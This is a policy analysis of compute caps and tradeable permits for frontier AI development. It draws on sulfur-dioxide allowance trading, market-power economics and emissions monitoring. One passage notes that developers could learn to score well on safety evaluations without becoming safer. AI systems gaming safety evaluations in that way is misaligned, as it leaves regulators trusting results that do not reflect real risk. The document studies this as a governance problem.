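### Permits for large training runs

In an article that the World Economic Forum published in February 2026, Christoph suggests that a regulator decide which training runs are high-stakes, using compute thresholds and other signs of capability. The cap for each period would cover only those runs, and developers would buy and trade permits for them. Independent evaluators assess each developer's safeguards and the risk of misuse, and their findings set a risk multiplier:

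permits needed = training compute × risk multiplier

Christoph gives no figures, but suppose a developer plans a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and has a multiplier of 1.5. It needs permits for 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If better safeguards lower the multiplier to 1.0, the developer needs permits for only 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and can sell the other 2.5 × 10²⁵. At an invented price of $2 million per 10²⁴ FLOP, those permits are worth $50 million, so the safeguards would pay for themselves if they cost less than that. Christoph wants to turn safety from what is often a public-relations claim into an expense that companies can reduce. He compares the idea to rules that make banks hold more capital against riskier assets.

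The multiplier makes the total training compute allowed under the cap depend on developers' evaluation results. In the sulfur programme, 8.95 million allowances permitted 8.95 million tons of emissions. Permits for 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would allow 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training if every developer had a multiplier of 1.5, and 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP if every multiplier fell to 0.5. That is reasonable if the evaluations are accurate. But if developers learn to score well without becoming safer, or evaluators become lenient, the cap would allow more training without any decision by the regulator.

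Christoph leaves the size of the cap and the length of the period open. He suggests that countries in a coalition recognise one another's audits, so that a developer doesn't have to repeat them in each country. He also warns that the monitoring needed to enforce permits could become a tool for government surveillance of private research.

### Allowances for running models

Bornstein and Bedi proposed a cap-and-trade system in January 2026 and revised it in May. It covers inference, which means running a trained model to answer users' requests, and exempts training. They think a cap on all compute would be harsh and unrealistic and would damage research. Inference also earns AI companies most of their revenue and produces a large share of the industry's emissions.

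Companies above a certain level of compute would receive free allowances each year, measured in units of electrical power. Bornstein and Bedi fear that companies would move abroad if they had to buy them. The allocation rule is:

allowances = output × benchmark × assistance factor

Output is the number of FLOP a company uses, the benchmark is a standard amount of power per FLOP, and the regulator sets each company's assistance factor. Suppose two companies each run 100 units of inference, the benchmark is one unit of power per unit of inference, and both have an assistance factor of 1. Each receives 100 allowances. The first company needs only 0.8 units of power per unit of inference, so it can run all 100 units and sell 20 allowances. The second needs 1.25, so it would have to buy 25 allowances to run all 100 units. Only 20 are for sale, so at least one company has to become more efficient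 or run less inference.

This looks like the main Phase II formula for sulfur, but it sets no fixed total and need not use output from a past period. Bornstein and Bedi cite the European Union's practice of measuring output by a two-year rolling average, under which a company that runs more inference now would earn more allowances later. They also expect the benchmark to fall as companies become more efficient, and total FLOP to fall with it. The formula doesn't guarantee that total FLOP will fall. If the benchmark and the power a company needs per FLOP both halve, the company gets half the allowances but can still run as much inference as before, using less electricity and the same amount of compute.

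They support the proposal with a simple mathematical model. A company chooses how many FLOP to use, *x*, to maximise:

utility = −*x*⁻ᵏ − *ax*

The first term is the loss from imperfect performance, which falls as compute rises, at a rate that depends on *k*. The second is the cost of computing, where each FLOP costs *a*. Without regulation, the best choice is *x* = (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k*+1)). If the company can buy and sell allowances at a price of *b* per FLOP, the best choice becomes *x* = (*k*/(*a*+*b*))^(1/(*k*+1)). This is always smaller, because each FLOP the company uses takes up an allowance it could have sold.

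With *k* = 1 and *a* = *b* = 0.01, usage falls from 10 units to about 7.1. As with sulfur, the free allocation affects who gains but not this number. A company with allowances for 10 units sells 2.9 and is better off than without the system, while a company with allowances for 5 has to buy 2.1 and is worse off.

The reduction follows from assuming a positive price, but in a real market the price depends on scarcity. If several identical companies each used 10 units and received allowances for 10, none would need to buy, so none could sell. The price would fall to zero and usage would stay at 10. The model therefore shows how companies would respond to a price, but not whether the allocation rule would create one.

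The system suits Bornstein and Bedi's aims of efficiency and wider access. But it could be counterproductive for slowing frontier AI, because it raises the cost of serving customers and not the cost of training. A company might respond by moving compute from customers to research, while the best-developed proposals for slowing AI try to move it from research to customers.

### Limits without trading

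Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil have drafted a treaty for a global compute cap. It would ban any AI system trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, about a thousandth of what the largest runs now use. Developers of systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show that they follow safeguards such as security requirements, risk assessments and outside audits. The purpose is to prevent AI at or above human level until governments are confident they can control it. Countries would review the limit at least once a year, since better methods will let developers build dangerous systems with less compute.

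This cap limits the compute used to train each system, but not the world's total. A developer could train a hundred systems with just under 10²⁴ FLOP each, much as a power plant under the old emission-rate rules could pollute more by burning more coal. Developers would have no quotas to trade because the treaty sets no total to divide among them.

Interest in slowing AI without banning it grew after July 2026, when employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). At launch it had signatures from staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta (Stan 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and the total later reached 1,171. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They fear that AI systems able to automate AI research could improve faster than people can understand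 or control them, and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development, which they say the world lacks. They do not endorse a quota or any other particular tool.

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows what pacing means or how it would work. He expects governments to attempt it soon anyway, and worries that they will adopt a flawed version if nobody has prepared a better one.

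The AI Futures Project has made the most detailed attempts to fill this gap. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) suggests that the government could start with a temporary pause, for example by making companies use all their compute to serve customers. The government could then set minimum shares, such as 70 percent of compute for customers and 25 percent for safety research, which would leave at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company that used this share to improve its models would be giving the improvements away, so auditors wouldn't need to decide whether each project was really about safety.

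Instead of minimum shares, the government could restrict which models companies use to automate AI research, perhaps to those that finished training at least nine months earlier. The group would ideally limit risk itself, for example to a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month, and have outside assessors judge compliance. They admit this would take longer to prepare. It would also rely on subjective judgements, so an incompetent or malicious government could do more damage with it.

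By November the group was concentrating on compute. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that companies should first report how they divide their compute and let independent auditors check the reports. A week later, Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed capping the share a company spends on capabilities research. They illustrate the shift with a made-up company:

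| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research, including customer traffic used for training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

They roughly estimate that a stricter cap of 15 percent, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. By this they mean a period of runaway progress from AI systems rapidly improving AI. They think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to set up a more durable regime, such as the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*.

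The cap covers research as well as training because of what Lifland calls a software overhang. If a rule delays only training runs, researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay. When a large run goes ahead, those improvements all take effect at once, and other countries may have stolen them by then. Christoph's permits have this weakness because they cover only high-stakes training runs. A research cap avoids it, but only if regulators can define capabilities research. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) prefer a definition that includes some harmless work to one that misses work that speeds up progress.

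Some people in this debate would not start with a compute cap. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (posting as elifland and romeo, 2026) respond to a proposal to stop companies from using their newest models internally. They rate compute caps as about as good as that proposal or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. The think tank IFP would shift compute away from automated AI research only after that research crossed a threshold for severe risk.

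Where the freed compute goes also matters. In Larsen and Dean's example, capabilities research loses 46 percentage points, of which 32 go to customers and 14 to monitoring and other research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) models a company that can take compute for safety research from either its customers or its capabilities research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, moving compute from customers to safety early on cuts it to 51 percent. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research lowered it by at most one more percentage point. These numbers depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research produces results, which nobody knows. If they are roughly right, a cap that mainly sends compute to customers misses much of the available benefit.

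The table compares the proposals that specify a limit on compute.

| Proposal | What it limits | Who holds the right | Tradeable? | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christoph | Total compute for high-stakes training, weighted by risk | Developers that buy permits | Yes | Safer development |
| Bornstein and Bedi | Power for inference | Large AI companies, free of charge | Yes | Efficiency and access |
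| Miotti and Wasil | Compute per AI system | Nobody above the limit | No | Preventing human-level AI for now |
| Lifland and colleagues | Share of compute left after minimums for customers and safety | Each company | No | Slower progress and more safety research |
| Larsen and Dean | Share of compute for capabilities research | Each company | No | Slower progress |

### What trading would add, and what it might undo

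Suppose the government adopted a 15 percent cap on capabilities research and let companies sell any part of their quota they didn't use. Company A has 1 million AI chips, B has 400,000 and C has 200,000. A and B use their full quotas, while C mostly serves customers and does little research. A then buys C's unused quota and persuades B to sell all of its quota.

| Company | Limit on research chips | Used without trade | Used after trade |
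|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150,000 | 150,000 | 230,000 |
| B | 60,000 | 60,000 | 0 |
| C | 30,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Total | 240,000 | 220,000 | 240,000 |

All three companies gain, or they wouldn't have traded. B gets paid to leave a race it was probably losing, and its chips can serve customers instead. The regulator can also learn from the price how much the cap costs companies, as the EPA did from the sulfur allowance auctions. Trading would help newcomers too. Under a 15 percent cap, a start-up with 10,000 chips and no customers could use only 1,500 of them for research, unless the rule exempted small companies. With trading, it could buy the right to use the rest for research.

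Trading also gives companies a reason to go further than the rules require. Under Christoph's system, a developer that already has enough permits can still profit from improving its safeguards, because a lower multiplier leaves it with more permits to sell. Without trading, it would have no financial reason to improve its safeguards until it next ran short of permits.

But total research compute in the example rises by 9 percent, because C's unused rights are now in use. A regulator could fix this by setting a lower cap from the start. The rise in A's research compute, from 150,000 chips to 230,000, is harder to fix. The sulfur programme aimed to cut a national total, so it mattered relatively little which plant emitted a given ton, although trading did move some pollution towards more crowded places. People who want to slow frontier AI worry most about the most capable system, which will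 probably come from the company with the most research compute. A trade that gives that company more compute can bring the system closer even if the total stays the same.

For the same reason, letting permits go to the highest bidder is hard to reconcile with one of Christoph's complaints, that a handful of firms dominate frontier AI. The multiplier would help only if the largest bidders were also the riskiest. A limit on how many permits one company can hold would address the problem more directly, but it would rule out some of the trades that save the most money.

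Allowing companies to save permits, known as banking, could cause a similar problem. Banking led power plants to cut sulfur emissions earlier, but a developer that saved training permits for three years could use them all on one very large run. Bornstein and Bedi allow banking, but they cap inference, where using many saved permits at once would only mean running more of services such as customer support. A training quota would need permits that expire, or a separate limit on the compute used in each run.

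A percentage cap also doesn't fix the total amount of research compute, because a company that doubles its chips doubles its research limit. If companies could sell research rights, each new chip would give its owner the right to use 15 percent of a chip for research, and the owner could sell that right. The cap would then subsidise buying chips. Tradeable quotas would have to start from a fixed amount of compute, as the sulfur programme started from a fixed tonnage.

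*Plan A* keeps its tradeable permits separate from its limits on developers. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a world that delays superintelligence until 2040, publishes all AI research and lets dozens of companies catch up with the frontier. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says every company would work under the same compute ceiling, so ten to fifteen would have about equally good AI. If companies could trade parts of that ceiling, one could get ahead by buying from the others. The plan's tradeable permits are for hardware. They might extend to ordinary phones and laptops if production were set to reach about twice today's level, because someone might then link enough of them to train a frontier model. Manufacturers could avoid the limit by redesigning their chips so that they couldn't train AI.

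### Thresholds in current law

Existing laws use compute to decide which models to regulate. The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes the duties of a developer that crosses it, which include evaluating the model and assessing its risks. California's SB 53, enacted after the governor vetoed SB 1047, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank review of the laws in California, New York and Illinois, finds that they focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

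The run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the earlier example would trigger duties in the EU but fall below California's threshold. Either law would let the developer follow it with ten more runs of the same size without needing anyone's unused share. Christoph's system, with a multiplier of 1.5, would require permits for 8.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP to cover all eleven runs, leaving that much less for other developers to use.

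*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* supports using compute to pick out models for closer scrutiny, but argues that it is too crude a measure of risk to settle high-stakes decisions directly. A quota would use compute to settle such a decision, since a developer without permits couldn't train even a safe model. Christoph's multiplier partly answers this objection. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, criticises current rules for focusing on training when models increasingly gain capability from extra computation during use. Permits for training runs wouldn't cover that computation either.

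No jurisdiction appears to have adopted a compute quota for AI developers, tradeable or otherwise. The strongest bills before the US Congress in December 2026, the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts, would instead create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). MONITOR would also require a licence before release.

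The AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, is probably the closest any government has come to a quota. As Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* explains, the framework capped exports of computing power to a middle tier of countries and required large American cloud companies to keep at least half of their capacity in the United States. The caps were meant to keep frontier training in the United States and trusted partner countries, but they did not limit how much training companies did there. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework.

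## Are frontier AI developers few enough to regulate and numerous enough to trade?

When Congress wrote Phase I of the sulfur programme, it could list every source by name. The 263 generating units belonged to just 61 utilities. A coal-fired plant needs a railway or river to bring its fuel, water to cool it and a connection to the grid. Its owner could close it but could not move it abroad or hide it from an inspector.

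The utilities were also used to supervision because, as Stavins notes, state commissions regulated the generation and distribution of electricity. EPA therefore already knew who the polluters were and who owned them. It needed instruments on their smokestacks and a registry of who held which allowances.

The Acid Rain Program's 61 utilities were enough for a market, though not a crowded one. Montero (2009), in *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets*, reports that four firms received 43 percent of the allowances for 1995 to 1999. Utilities also covered most shortfalls internally rather than buying from one another. Far fewer companies develop frontier AI, so a regulator could supervise them more easily, but they would find it harder to trade quotas.

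### Counting the candidates

Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) puts the number of American companies at the frontier at five to ten. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba would add several more if the quotas covered them. A regulator could also set quotas for individual models, data centres, chip owners or chip makers instead of developers.

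Models are more numerous than developers, and new ones keep appearing. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the EU AI Act. Data centres are more numerous still. In 2025, researchers working with Epoch AI published a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers, which they estimated covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity. Very few of these sites could host a frontier training run. The largest at the time, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips and drew about 300 megawatts.

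The owners of these sites are fewer. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the largest cloud businesses, and dozens of smaller companies also rent out AI chips. Some developers depend on cloud providers. Anthropic, for example, trains its models partly on chips that belong to Amazon and Google. A quota on owners would make cloud providers responsible for knowing what their customers do with the chips. Google would appear on almost any list of regulated companies, because it designs chips, rents them out and trains frontier models.

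The chip industry is the most concentrated of all. Nvidia designs most AI chips, a handful of companies including AMD, Google and Amazon design most of the rest, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all the advanced ones sold outside China. American permit trading has regulated an industry's supplies before. When the United States phased out leaded petrol in the 1980s, the tradeable unit was the lead in the fuel, so nobody had to measure each car's exhaust. Stavins recommends the same approach for carbon dioxide, because emissions are roughly proportional to the carbon in the fuel and power plants have no practical way to scrub them out.

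A developer can use the same chip to train a frontier model one month and to answer customers' questions the next. A cap on chip production, like the one in *Plan A*, therefore limits every use of AI at once. It also does nothing about chips already sold.

| Where the quota applies | Rough count | What the regulator would need to know | What the quota would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production | One main manufacturer and a handful of designers | How many chips each company makes | Existing chips, and what buyers do with new ones |
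| Cloud providers and other large owners | Dozens | What each customer runs | Small owners |
| AI data centres | Hundreds or more | What each site runs | Work split between sites |
| Frontier developers | Five to ten in the United States | How each company uses its own and rented chips | Smaller developers |
| Models above 10²⁵ FLOP | More than 30 by mid-2025 | The compute behind each model | Experiments, and compute used after training |

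The developer is the most natural holder of a quota that limits training or research, because it decides what the chips do. Cloud providers and chip makers would be more useful for checking developers' reports. If a developer reported using 100,000 chips and its suppliers' records showed that it had bought or rented 150,000, an auditor would know to ask about the other 50,000.

### Why regulate companies and not models

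Ball and Ramakrishnan reach a similar conclusion for AI regulation in general. They want legal duties to depend on characteristics of a company, such as its yearly spending, rather than the compute used for a particular model. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. Lawmakers could change the amount, or count only spending on compute.

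One reason is that a model's training compute is a poor guide to what it can do. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the bill would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini. They expect the list of leading companies to change much more slowly than the technical features of the leading models. They also expect lawmakers without technical training to find the list easier to follow.

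Some dangers also don't come from any single model. A company might fail to protect an algorithmic secret that a foreign government then steals, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Two models might be dangerous only in combination. Rules about models have to define when a modified model counts as a new one, which gets harder as developers build systems by adjusting and combining existing models. This question matters much less if the law covers the company.

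Ball and Ramakrishnan consider the objection that a developer could divide its spending among several subsidiaries, each below $1 billion. Banking and labour law already have tests for treating companies under common control as one, and they expect such tricks to be obvious in an industry with so few companies. They are more troubled by the objection that if dangerous capabilities spread to developers well behind the frontier, a law for the biggest spenders would miss many of those developers. They admit they have no very good answer, though they think the frontier would still need its own rules.

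They discuss duties ranging from disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face, without endorsing any in particular, and they don't propose a quota. But their argument is useful for designing one. If a limit covers all of a company's training in a year, the regulator doesn't have to assign each operation to a model, and the company gains nothing by splitting one large run into ten small ones. That removes one of the weaknesses Christoph sees in permits for large runs.

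A spending threshold leaves a different gap, because companies could outsource training to developers below it. A developer that spent $900 million would need no permits, so a larger competitor that had run out could pay it to train a model and then license the result. Stavins calls the equivalent problem in pollution control leakage, where emissions move from regulated sources to unregulated ones. A regulator could reduce it by counting any training that a covered company pays for, whoever carries it out.

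### Chips can move

AI servers are harder for a regulator to track than power plants. A server with eight advanced AI chips fits in a crate, and its owner can resell it, ship it abroad or rent it to someone on another continent.

Smuggling is common enough to matter. American export controls forbid the sale of many advanced chips to China without a licence. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 the US Justice Department accused a network of exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. Prosecutors said workers in American warehouses had replaced the Nvidia labels with those of an invented company.

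Developers that rent chips don't need to smuggle them. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives holding training data for an AI model. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre, so the chips stayed where the seller expected them to be.

Several proposals would have chips report where they are. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, called for location checks on exported AI chips, and Nvidia has developed software that customers can use to track their own. In one method, a trusted server sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres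 away, which can be enough to rule out a country. A location check doesn't show what the chip is computing or for whom, so it would not have caught the engineers in Malaysia.

Chips are harder to hide in large numbers. The central estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips is not far below the number in Colossus, but those chips went to many buyers in small lots. Using them together for one large training run would require a building with a great deal of electricity, cooling and fast networking, so a frontier data centre, like a power plant, is hard to hide. A company that already owns a million chips would also gain little from hiding a few thousand more. Smuggling is therefore a smaller problem for a quota on the largest American developers than for export controls. The bigger risk is that a developer unknown to the regulator assembles enough compute to matter, especially in a country outside the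 regime.

### How a large developer could move the price

The usual case for permit trading assumes that no participant can affect the price. *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights* (Hahn 1982, published as a journal article in 1984) models a market in which one large firm can affect the price and trades with a group of small firms that take it as given.

Suppose a regulator issues 100 training permits to five developers, one leader and four smaller companies. Each developer values another permit less the more it already has. To a developer using *e* permits, one more is worth 80 − *e* million dollars if it is the leader and 80 − 4*e* million if it is one of the smaller companies. In a perfectly competitive market, the price would be $30 million. The leader would use 50 permits and the others 12.5 each, where all five would value another permit at the market price.

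Now suppose the leader starts with 80 permits and each of the others with 5. A competitive market would have the leader sell 30. But the leader knows that each extra sale lowers the price of all the permits it sells. If it sells *x* permits, the price is 60 − *x*, so its revenue is *x*(60 − *x*) and one more sale adds 60 − 2*x*. The permit it gives up is worth *x* to the leader itself. It therefore stops selling when

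60 − 2*x* = *x*

which gives *x* = 20. The price is $40 million, the leader keeps 60 permits and the others have 10 each. Compared with the competitive outcome, the leader is $150 million better off and the others are $250 million worse off, so $100 million of the value of trading disappears.

A leader that starts with too few permits has the opposite incentive, to hold the price down. With only 20 permits, it would buy 30 more in a competitive market, but each purchase raises the price of all the others, so it buys just 20 and the price falls to $20 million. Hahn found that the distortion disappears only when the large firm's initial allocation equals what it would use in a competitive market, which is 50 permits here. The rule that the distribution of free permits doesn't affect who cuts emissions fails when one company is large enough. Hahn and Stavins (2010) checked that rule against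 existing programmes in *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance* and found that it held in some but not all of them.

Hahn's large firm wants only to spend less on permits. Misiolek and Elder (1989), in *Exclusionary manipulation of markets for pollution rights*, added a second motive. If the small firms also compete with the large firm in the final product market, it can raise their costs by holding on to permits or buying more than it needs. Suppose each permit the leader keeps from the other four adds $30 million to its profits, because customers switch to its models. The table shows how this changes the example.

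| Permits the leader starts with | Permits it uses if it only wants to save on permits | Price | Permits it uses if it also wants to hold back competitors | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 60 | $40 million | 70 | $50 million |
| 50 | 50 | $30 million | 60 | $40 million |
| 20 | 40 | $20 million | 50 | $30 million |

Giving the leader 50 permits no longer solves the problem, because the leader now buys 10 more. A leader that starts with 20 ends up with the competitive number, but only because its two motives happen to cancel out. To find such an allocation, a regulator would have to know what each permit is worth to each company, and one supposed advantage of trading was that the regulator wouldn't need this information.

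Exclusion was probably a minor concern in the sulfur market. Most utilities sold power to local customers at regulated prices, so a utility in Ohio won no customers by keeping allowances from one in Georgia. AI developers sell similar products to the same customers around the world, and several of their leaders believe they are racing to build the most powerful technology in history. For them, a permit might be worth more for stopping a competitor than for training a model. In most of these cases, the leader also ends up with more compute than it would in a competitive market, which is a further concern for people who want to slow the most capable system.

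Frontier AI may not have a group of small firms to trade with. If all five to ten developers are large, each of them can move the permit price, and Montero shows that economists have trouble predicting what happens then. He considers two large firms, one with all the permits it could use and the other with none, and a group of small firms that together are about as big as one of them. In an extended version of Hahn's model, the large firms trade half as much with each other as would be efficient. If the small firms almost vanish, there is almost no trade, and total costs are twice what the two large firms could achieve by bargaining. Montero finds this prediction unreasonable because two large firms could make a deal with each other.

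A newer model by the economists Malueg and Yates leaves out the small firms. Every company tells a central market how many permits it would trade at each price. Buyers understate what permits are worth to them, sellers overstate it, and trade falls short of the efficient amount but doesn't stop. The shortfall shrinks as the number of companies grows. Montero also objects to this model, because its results depend on restricting what the companies can report. Without that restriction, he expects it to allow many outcomes, including perfect competition. So theory gives good reason to expect too little trade among five developers, but no reliable estimate of the shortfall.

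### Auctions, holding limits and rules for resale

The government could auction every permit, so that the leader has no free allocation to withhold. In the five-developer example, if the auction has a single price and the leader wants only to save money, the leader would hold back its bids to keep the price down and end up with 33 permits at $13 million each. The other four developers would get about 17 each. The public would lose revenue, but the leader would have less compute than under perfect competition, which many supporters of a cap would welcome.

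An auction works less well against exclusion, in which the leading developer buys permits to keep them from competitors. If each permit kept from competitors were worth $80 million to the leader, it would buy 60 permits and push the price up to $40 million. EPA's sulfur auctions are a poor guide here because they covered so few of the allowances.

A limit on holdings stops a developer from buying everyone else's permits, however much it is willing to pay. In the example, a limit of 50 would produce the competitive outcome even if the leader had started with 80, because it would have to sell 30. But a limit of 40 would waste as much value as the leader's market power did, and the regulator has no easy way to tell which limit is right. It would also need to count permits held by subsidiaries and close partners toward the limit, using the common-control tests that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe.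 A regulator concerned mainly with safety might accept some loss of efficiency and set the limit according to how much compute it is willing to let one company use.

The regulator could also control resale. It could require developers to offer unused permits in a public auction, where a seller can't choose its buyer, or cancel permits that nobody uses by a certain date. Cancellation removes the gain from buying permits only to withhold them, although a company could still waste compute to avoid it. Or the regulator could require approval for each trade. Stavins advises against this, given EPA's experience in the 1970s, but his advice suits a market with thousands of small trades. Ten developers might make only a few dozen trades a year, and each could shift the balance of power in the industry, much as a merger does. Reviewing them seems manageable and worth some delay.

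### What compute futures show

In 2026 several exchanges began building a different kind of compute market. CME Group (2026), which runs the largest American futures exchanges, announced in August that it planned to launch two contracts on October 5. They track the hourly cost of renting two Nvidia chips, the H100 and the newer B200. According to *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* (Chmiel, 2026), two competitors, ICE and Architect, were developing contracts based on other price benchmarks.

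Each CME contract covers 730 hours on one chip, or about a month, and settles in cash rather than computing time, according to CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy*. If the index stands at $3 an hour, a contract is worth $2,190. A developer that buys at $3 and sees the index rise to $4 receives $730, which offsets the higher rent it pays for chips. A data centre owner can sell contracts to protect itself against a fall. Holding a contract does not give a developer permission to train a model.

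The launch depended on the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets. Its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) raises concerns that companies negotiate most compute deals in private, that prices vary widely between providers and regions, and that one hour of rented compute may not be a good substitute for another. The commission also worries that dominant companies could manipulate prices. It asks, for example, whether a provider could shift an index by changing its advertised rates or by declining to trade while the index is being calculated.

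CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, asked why the review was taking so long when the prediction market Kalshi already offered a similar product (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*). The October date passed without approval, and the commission extended its review to November 9, citing "novel or complex issues" (EconoTimes, 2026, *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures*). In late October, Srinivasan (2026) reported in *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* that the commission's request for comment had drawn more than 100 responses.

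These plans show that many businesses want a public price for compute and a way to insure against changes in that price. Some of the CFTC's doubts would not apply to permits, because a government can make every permit identical, unlike hours of rented compute, and can publish every transfer, as EPA did with sulfur allowances. The concern about dominant companies is more serious for permits, because far fewer companies would use them than rent chips.

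Futures also attract banks and investment funds, and a permit market could admit them too, since anyone could own a sulfur allowance. These investors would help against a leader that tried to push the price down, because they could buy cheap permits and hold them. They would help less if the leader refused to sell, because they cannot create new permits.

A regulator also could not infer the value of a permit from the rental price of chips, and the two could even move in opposite directions. A stricter cap on research would make research permits more expensive, but it would also leave more chips free for other work, which would tend to lower rents.

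## How were sulfur dioxide emissions measured well enough to trade?

A company has no reason to pay for an allowance to cover a ton of emissions that nobody measures, and if it already holds that allowance, it can sell it. Suppose a plant holds 10,000 allowances, emits 10,000 tons and reports 9,000. It can sell 1,000 allowances to a second plant, which emits another 1,000 tons and reports them honestly. Both plants appear to comply, but together they have emitted 1,000 tons more than their allowances cover.

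The legal scholar McAllister, in *The enforcement challenge of cap-and-trade regulation*, points out that cheating does more damage in a permit market than under older kinds of regulation. If one plant breaks an emission-rate rule, other plants still have to make the same cuts. In a permit market, the cheating plant can sell the allowances it should have surrendered, which lets an honest plant avoid cutting and lowers the allowance price for everyone. If owners can bank allowances, the unsurrendered ones can also cover extra emissions years later.

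The Acid Rain Program needed an emissions total for every plant. EPA set out how to produce these totals in Part 75 of Title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations, first published in January 1993, two years before the programme took effect. Owners must report emissions for every hour a unit runs, including start-ups, shutdowns and breakdowns. Other trading programmes, such as the Cross-State Air Pollution Rule, later adopted the same rules, according to EPA's *Part 75 Emissions Monitoring Technical Questions and Answers* (2025).

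### From smokestack gas to tons

Coal-fired units must monitor their emissions continuously, using instruments that take readings from the smokestack whenever the unit is operating. One instrument measures the concentration of sulfur dioxide in the exhaust gas, in parts per million. Many systems draw gas through a probe and pipe it to an analyser in a climate-controlled shelter, while some shine a beam of light across the stack. A second instrument measures how much gas is flowing. Each takes a reading at least every 15 minutes, and a computer averages the readings for each hour.

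EPA's *Plain English Guide to the Part 75 Rule* (2009) describes the calculation that follows:

pounds of sulfur dioxide per hour = concentration × gas flow × conversion constant

The constant converts a volume of gas into a weight. One part per million is one cubic foot of sulfur dioxide in a million cubic feet of exhaust, and a cubic foot of sulfur dioxide weighs about 0.166 pounds. Suppose a large coal unit sends 75 million cubic feet of gas up its stack in an hour, with a sulfur dioxide concentration of 800 ppm. The gas contains 60,000 cubic feet of sulfur dioxide, which weigh 9,960 pounds, or about 5 tons. The owner needs about five allowances for that hour, and about 40,000 for a year of 8,000 operating hours.

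Gas swirls and moves unevenly inside a stack, so the position of the instruments matters. Under the regulation, a flow monitor should preferably sit at least eight stack diameters past the last bend or obstruction and two before the next, according to J. J. Keller's *Appendix A to Part 75* (2023). The owner also has to correct for water vapour if one instrument measures wet gas and the other dry gas.

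### How accurate the instruments had to be

A monitoring system must pass a series of tests before EPA certifies it, and owners repeat most of them for as long as the unit runs. The table lists the main limits.

| Test | How often | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sulfur dioxide monitor against gas of known concentration, before certification | Daily for seven days | Within 2.5% of span |
| The same test in normal operation | Daily | Within 5% of span |
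| Gas and flow monitors against an independent reference method | Twice a year, or once if within 7.5% | Within 10% |
| Ratio of gas flow to the unit's output, for larger units | Quarterly | Within 15% of the expected ratio (10% after correction for low readings) |

The span is roughly the top of the range the monitor has to cover. The owner sets it at 1 to 1.25 times the highest concentration the unit's fuel could produce. The daily limit is a percentage of the span, not of the reading, so the permitted error is proportionally larger when the concentration is low. With a span of 2,000 ppm, a monitor can be off by 100 ppm and still pass, which is an error of 12.5 percent when the true concentration is 800 ppm. The daily test is good for catching a monitor that has broken or drifted badly. A quarterly test with gases of several known concentrations checks the rest of the range.

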